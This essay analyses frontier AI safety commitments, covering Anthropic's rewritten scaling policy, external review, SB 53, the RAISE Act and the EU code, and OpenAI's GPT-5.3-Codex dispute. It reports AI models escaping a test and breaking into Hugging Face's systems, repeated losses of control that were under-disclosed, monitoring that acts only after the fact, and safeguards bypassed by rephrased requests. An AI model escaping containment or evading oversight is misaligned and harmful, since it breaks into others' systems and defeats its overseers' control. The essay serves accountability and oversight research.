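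Habryka argues that Anthropic benefited from its old policy, because employees could justify working there and critics held back. He also thinks the policy misled people about security. Some supported racing against China because they assumed Anthropic could keep its weights from Chinese spies. Habryka had called this unrealistic for years, and employees had told him to defer to the company's security experts. He thinks Anthropic should never have made the promise in the old policy, and that it should not have forced a pause now. He still wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but for other reasons.

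Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to break a promise. He still thinks it should lose trust, even if the change was right. He sees a pattern, since many people had earlier believed that Anthropic would not advance the capabilities of the best models, and it later did. In his view, its policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent", and outsiders have to decide how much to trust its leaders.

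His other main objection is that if the company best known for caution says it can't stop alone, its competitors have an excuse not to stop either. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious circle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and faster development encourages companies to weaken their commitments further. In the formula above, each company that speeds up raises *C* for all the others.

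There is still little evidence that this has happened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a broader retreat in July, but one of its main examples was companies' growing willingness to work with armed forces, which has little to do with capability thresholds. It would also be hard to show that any company loosened its policy because Anthropic had.

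Some readers thought Anthropic had given up just when the policy should have become useful. In the comments under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that the company could have announced that its old commitments were now being triggered, that nobody could tell whether the models were dangerous, and that governments or the leading developers had to act. This reader saw no reason to expect agreement about the risk until Anthropic had made a public sacrifice. Karnofsky expects that such an announcement would have failed, though neither he nor the commenter can show what would have happened.

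The same readers disagreed about whether Anthropic should have foreseen how ambiguous its thresholds would be. One recalled people warning about it. Another knew of no critics who had proposed better criteria at the time and asked for examples. A third replied that the people building the technology were responsible for finding such criteria and should not build it if they couldn't.

Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at an important cost. The training delay and the pause on releases that Eadicicco reported in November count somewhat against him. But six weeks is hardly an extended period, and the company's shares rose on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have thought the cost important.

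### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

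According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers specifically mentioned the loss of the pause commitment in February, and accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories six days later. It also reported that the share sale had raised over $81 billion, so the statement did not keep investors away.

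The breadth of the coalition shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it is not much evidence about the pause commitment. People who want AI built as fast as possible presumably signed for reasons other than wanting Anthropic to stop. "Quietly" is also a poor description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained on its website. It is a much better description of the company's earlier decision to drop its promise to define ASL-4 in advance.

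Twelve days later, Amodei (2026) gave the company's side of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues that a leading company can pull the industry towards better practices, since competitors copy whatever helps Anthropic to recruit, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

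Amodei thinks that developers must slow down, and he wants laws that include speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI. This fits Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy, because a developer that stops loses much less ground when the law also binds its competitors. But his promise to stop is weaker than the one Anthropic dropped, because it depends on what the company believes, and he names no test result that would change its mind.

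### GovAI's verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They describe three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but this would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

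They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends a release will not have the same effect. They are unsure whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the modest commitments it kept. They also think a company that blames competition for its choices should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has. Whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and what other companies do.

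Their three options leave out a promise to delay for a short, fixed time. Anthropic was unwilling to commit to a pause that might last for years, but in November it chose to delay training for at least six weeks. It could probably have promised a delay of that length in February and kept its word.

### What this means for someone drafting a policy

Karnofsky's argument implies that a drafter should ask the people who would build each measure whether they can finish it in time. Measures they can finish belong in the company's own commitments, and the rest in its recommendations to the industry. A company might judge too many measures unachievable, so it should also publish the gap between what it will do and what it thinks would be safe.

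The critics mostly object to the wording. A condition belongs in the same sentence as the promise it limits, but Anthropic put its old escape clause in a footnote. A drafter should write "we will" only for what the company would still do if it stood to lose a lot, and "we intend to" or "we recommend" for everything else. Employees should not describe the policy as more binding than it is.

Williams and Freund suggest some easy, unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing or funding for the safety goals, or board approval before the company deploys a model above a certain capability level.

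Promises that depend on competitors need some way to make them credible. One of Mowshowitz's readers half-seriously proposed that Anthropic sell OpenAI an option to exchange two OpenAI shares and $1,000 for one Anthropic share. If OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic broke its word and pulled ahead, OpenAI could use the option to share in the gains. A deposit is a simpler version of the same idea. Larkfield might write:

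> We will not train a model that we expect to reach our threshold until SL4 security works, and we will wait at least four months if necessary. We have placed $60 million with an outside trustee, who will give it to charity if we break this promise. After four months, we may continue without SL4 security only if another developer already has a comparable model and protects it less well than we would protect ours. Before continuing, we will tell our employees, our board and the government that we do not consider our own development safe. We will announce any weakening of this section six months before it takes effect.

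On the figures in the earlier table, the deposit makes waiting slightly cheaper for Larkfield than continuing. The notice period is longer than the minimum wait, so the company can't start a pause and then escape it by rewriting the policy. Karnofsky's objection to rigid rules still applies, because the four months might achieve little. But Larkfield would know in advance how large that mistake would be, which Anthropic could not have known when it promised a pause with no limit.

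## How outsiders can check that the measures moved

Larkfield's $60 million deposit can protect people only if the trustee can tell whether the company broke its promise. The trustee would need to know when Larkfield began training its next model and whether its SL4 security worked by then. Larkfield's staff know when training began and when the security started working, but readers of its policy don't.

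An outsider needs several kinds of evidence to establish that a measure came in time, and the most important kind is usually the hardest to get.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| A dated statement of present measures and the threshold | What the developer promised, and when | Everyone |
| A comparison of successive versions | Whether the developer raised a measure or relaxed a rule | Everyone who can find the old versions |
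| Results of attempts to defeat the measure | Whether it worked, and from what date | The developer and its testers; the public sees a selection |
| The dates when training and internal use began | Whether security, logging and alignment tests came first | The developer, and any reviewer it chooses to tell |
| Reports of deviations | Whether the measure ran everywhere, all the time | The developer, its staff and sometimes the victims |

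The easiest check is to compare versions of a policy. Anthropic keeps every version of its policy online, and by May 2026 its list of versions linked to marked-up comparisons for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. The list had no comparison for version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause, so readers had to compare it with the previous version themselves.

A measurable rule also lets outsiders find a violation without inside information. Gallagher gives an example from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and anyone could compare that score with the limit. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

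Dates are harder to check. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first told Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had run additional ones. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on a new model, so the public may have used that model for seven days while the published evaluations described the older one.

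Developers sometimes report their own deviations, as Anthropic did in October 2024 after a year under its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the 6× buffer that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal in every case. The new policy it published that day doubled the testing interval and removed the buffer, so the public learned about the buffer problem only when the requirement was dropped.

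A developer can make dates checkable without publishing everything. Larkfield could keep a private log and publish only a digital fingerprint of each entry, which is a short code computed from the text. If Larkfield later changed a single word, the code would no longer match. An entry might read:

> **4 February 2028.** SL4 security passed its final test; the outside firm's report is attached. **11 February 2028.** We began training the model we expect to reach our threshold. No employee has used it yet.

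The fingerprint would prove that Larkfield had written the entry by the day it published the code. A reviewer would still have to compare the log with the company's access records to check that the entry was true.

### Anthropic's reviewers, auditors and staff

Williams and Freund say that no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in as structured a way as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. The rules for checking those reports are therefore worth studying, both as a model and for their weaknesses.

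Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a model has passed the company's threshold for automated research and the report covering it is heavily redacted. Redactions count as heavy if they prevent a reader from judging whether the report's conclusions are right. Anthropic's own executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether a report meets that test. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers.

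Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do or supervise the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself.

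Anthropic may withhold information from the reviewers only when it must do so to obey the law or keep its legal rights. It can cut much more from the public version, including trade secrets, personal information and details that could help someone cause harm. The reviewers tell the public whether those cuts are reasonable and whether they hide anything that matters to a disagreement. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the company.

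These are good terms, but the review comes late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then, its chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy have normally approved the report and any plans that depend on it. Reviews can also take much longer. METR published its review of the August 2026 report's section on automated research 113 days after the date the report describes. A review that late can show that a measure was late, but it can't stop the company from using a model too early.

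The yearly outside check covers the policy's main procedures, not their results. For example, it could confirm that a Risk Report came out on schedule and addressed the required topics, but it would not assess whether thieves could get past the security the report describes. The policy doesn't promise to publish the check's findings.

Anthropic employees can check things that an annual reviewer would miss. They can report a possible violation to the executive in charge of the policy or to another executive outside that person's chain of command. If the report is about the conduct of the executive in charge, they must also be able to send it to a board member. The board gets a summary of all reports every quarter. If Anthropic confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public. It promises to protect staff from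 retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic is "effectively grading its own homework", because it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations do this kind of review and that it is treating external review as an experiment. Williams and Freund think a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them, because the organisations would know they had a customer.

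The objection is strongest for the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal just because it can't achieve it, but it can change a goal without any outsider's approval. A reviewer can find an error in the company's reasoning about risk, but has no comparable way to show that the company should have set more ambitious goals.

Outside review also depends on employees feeling free to talk to the reviewers. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. One of them said they were told the problem was how they had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

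### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk and follow them. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

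Besides setting out thresholds, the framework must explain how the developer chooses protective measures, secures the weights of unreleased models and manages the risks of internal use. A developer that makes a material change to it has 30 days to publish the new text and the reasons for the change. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

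*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind the law: companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The law should also produce evidence for better laws later. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, points out that companies choose the rules they have to follow. A developer can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

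Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing this. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding measures attached. The company's better-known promises remained voluntary, so it could drop its promise to pause without amending the document that California enforces. Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate so that its policy can focus on the most important risks and not on every legal duty. That is a fair reason for having two documents, but it doesn't explain why the binding one should contain weaker promises.

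SB 53 also has gaps in what it makes companies report. As passed, the law generally counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The law's whistleblower protections are also narrow. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments reduced the number of employees who qualify.

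New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks for more information about the future. Its safety and security chapter asks companies to outline the measures they would need for each tier of capability they define. They must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company has to explain its assumptions.

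The public may never see that estimate. Signatories give the full framework to the European Commission's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk.

The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission could evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The Commission's power over unreleased models is less certain, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers a company's internal tests.

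| Rules | Present measures | Future measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Describe them in Risk Reports, and report noteworthy deviations | Publish goals, which are not hard commitments |
| SB 53 | Describe them, follow the published framework and report certain incidents | Explain how thresholds will trigger measures; no date or lead time required |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with a shorter deadline for incidents | Much the same as SB 53 |
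| EU code of practice | Describe them to the AI Office in a report on each model | Define a tier not yet reached, outline the measures for it and estimate when a model will pass the present tier |

None of these rules requires a developer to start building a measure by a particular date. The EU code comes closest, because under it a company that expects to reach the next tier in six months but needs a year to build the security for it will have documented that the security will be late.

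### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In November 2025, OpenAI had warned in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card that it expected its models to reach the High level for cyberattacks "in the near future". On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as the first to reach that level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model reached the company's threshold scores on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but could not rule it out.

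OpenAI had safeguards against misuse by customers and published some unflattering tests of them. In one, the British government's AI Security Institute found, in about 10 hours, a way of phrasing requests that often got past the safeguards. The dispute was about what the model might do inside OpenAI. The company's framework also called for safeguards against a deceptive or disobedient model at this level if staff used it on a large scale.

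OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for five months, but its system checked the model's actions only after the model had taken them. The company wrote that this could not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it argues that its safeguards are sufficient. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required.

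OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, and said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project said an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for autonomous work.

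OpenAI's explanation is inconsistent about missing evidence. The company treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule out that level of capability. It admitted that it also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to do less. It also published its interpretation on the day of the launch, when the rule would already have applied. Anthropic had similarly narrowed its security standard eight days before it needed the change.

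To OpenAI's credit, the critics found much of their evidence in its own system card. A company that disclosed less about its monitoring would have been harder to accuse, which is a good reason to require every company to disclose such details.

In February, California's Attorney General would not say whether the state was investigating. The question came up again in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston argued that models that had worked independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The attack shows how soon the missing safeguards mattered, although it involved newer models and so does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability.

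eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had since tightened its test environments, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and begun to rewrite its framework. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported that the company now wanted a stricter version of SB 53, a law it had once opposed.

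By September the Midas Project had made a simpler complaint. In May, OpenAI had published a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the law, and promised to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks. One of these risks is loss of control, defined as being unable to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents for three major releases since then. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to the tests it publishes under its older framework, which has no assessment for loss of control. A reader can check this complaint in a few minutes by looking for the promised tiers in the documents.

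On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and learned that it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

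These are allegations, and the case concerns a different event, so it may never determine whether OpenAI broke SB 53 in February. But investigators with subpoenas obtained a count about three times the public one, even though the state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents.

### Ten questions for judging a policy

Some of these questions match recommendations from outside graders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) recommended that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable, tell the authorities when it crosses one, and assess the risks of internal use before giving most of its staff access to a model.

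A reader with little time should start with the fifth question, because a developer can't show that it prepared early without giving the dates.

1. What does the developer do now about security, internal controls and alignment, and what would an outsider have to find to prove the description false?
2. At what level of capability would those measures stop being enough, and which one would fail first?
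3. Which test results will make the developer act, and what will it do if the results are unclear?
4. When does the developer expect to reach the threshold, and how long will each stronger measure take to build and test?
5. When did each measure start working, and when did training, internal use and outside access begin?
6. Who has tried to defeat the measures, how much time and access did they have, and has the developer published their successes?
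7. Which models, workplaces and people do the measures leave out, including contractors and cloud providers?
8. What will the developer do if a measure is late, and what will it lose if it breaks that promise?
9. Has the developer changed or reinterpreted a rule shortly before the rule would have applied, and could it have given the same reasons a year earlier?
10. Who outside the company can see the full evidence and publish a disagreement, and which of the developer's promises can a regulator enforce?
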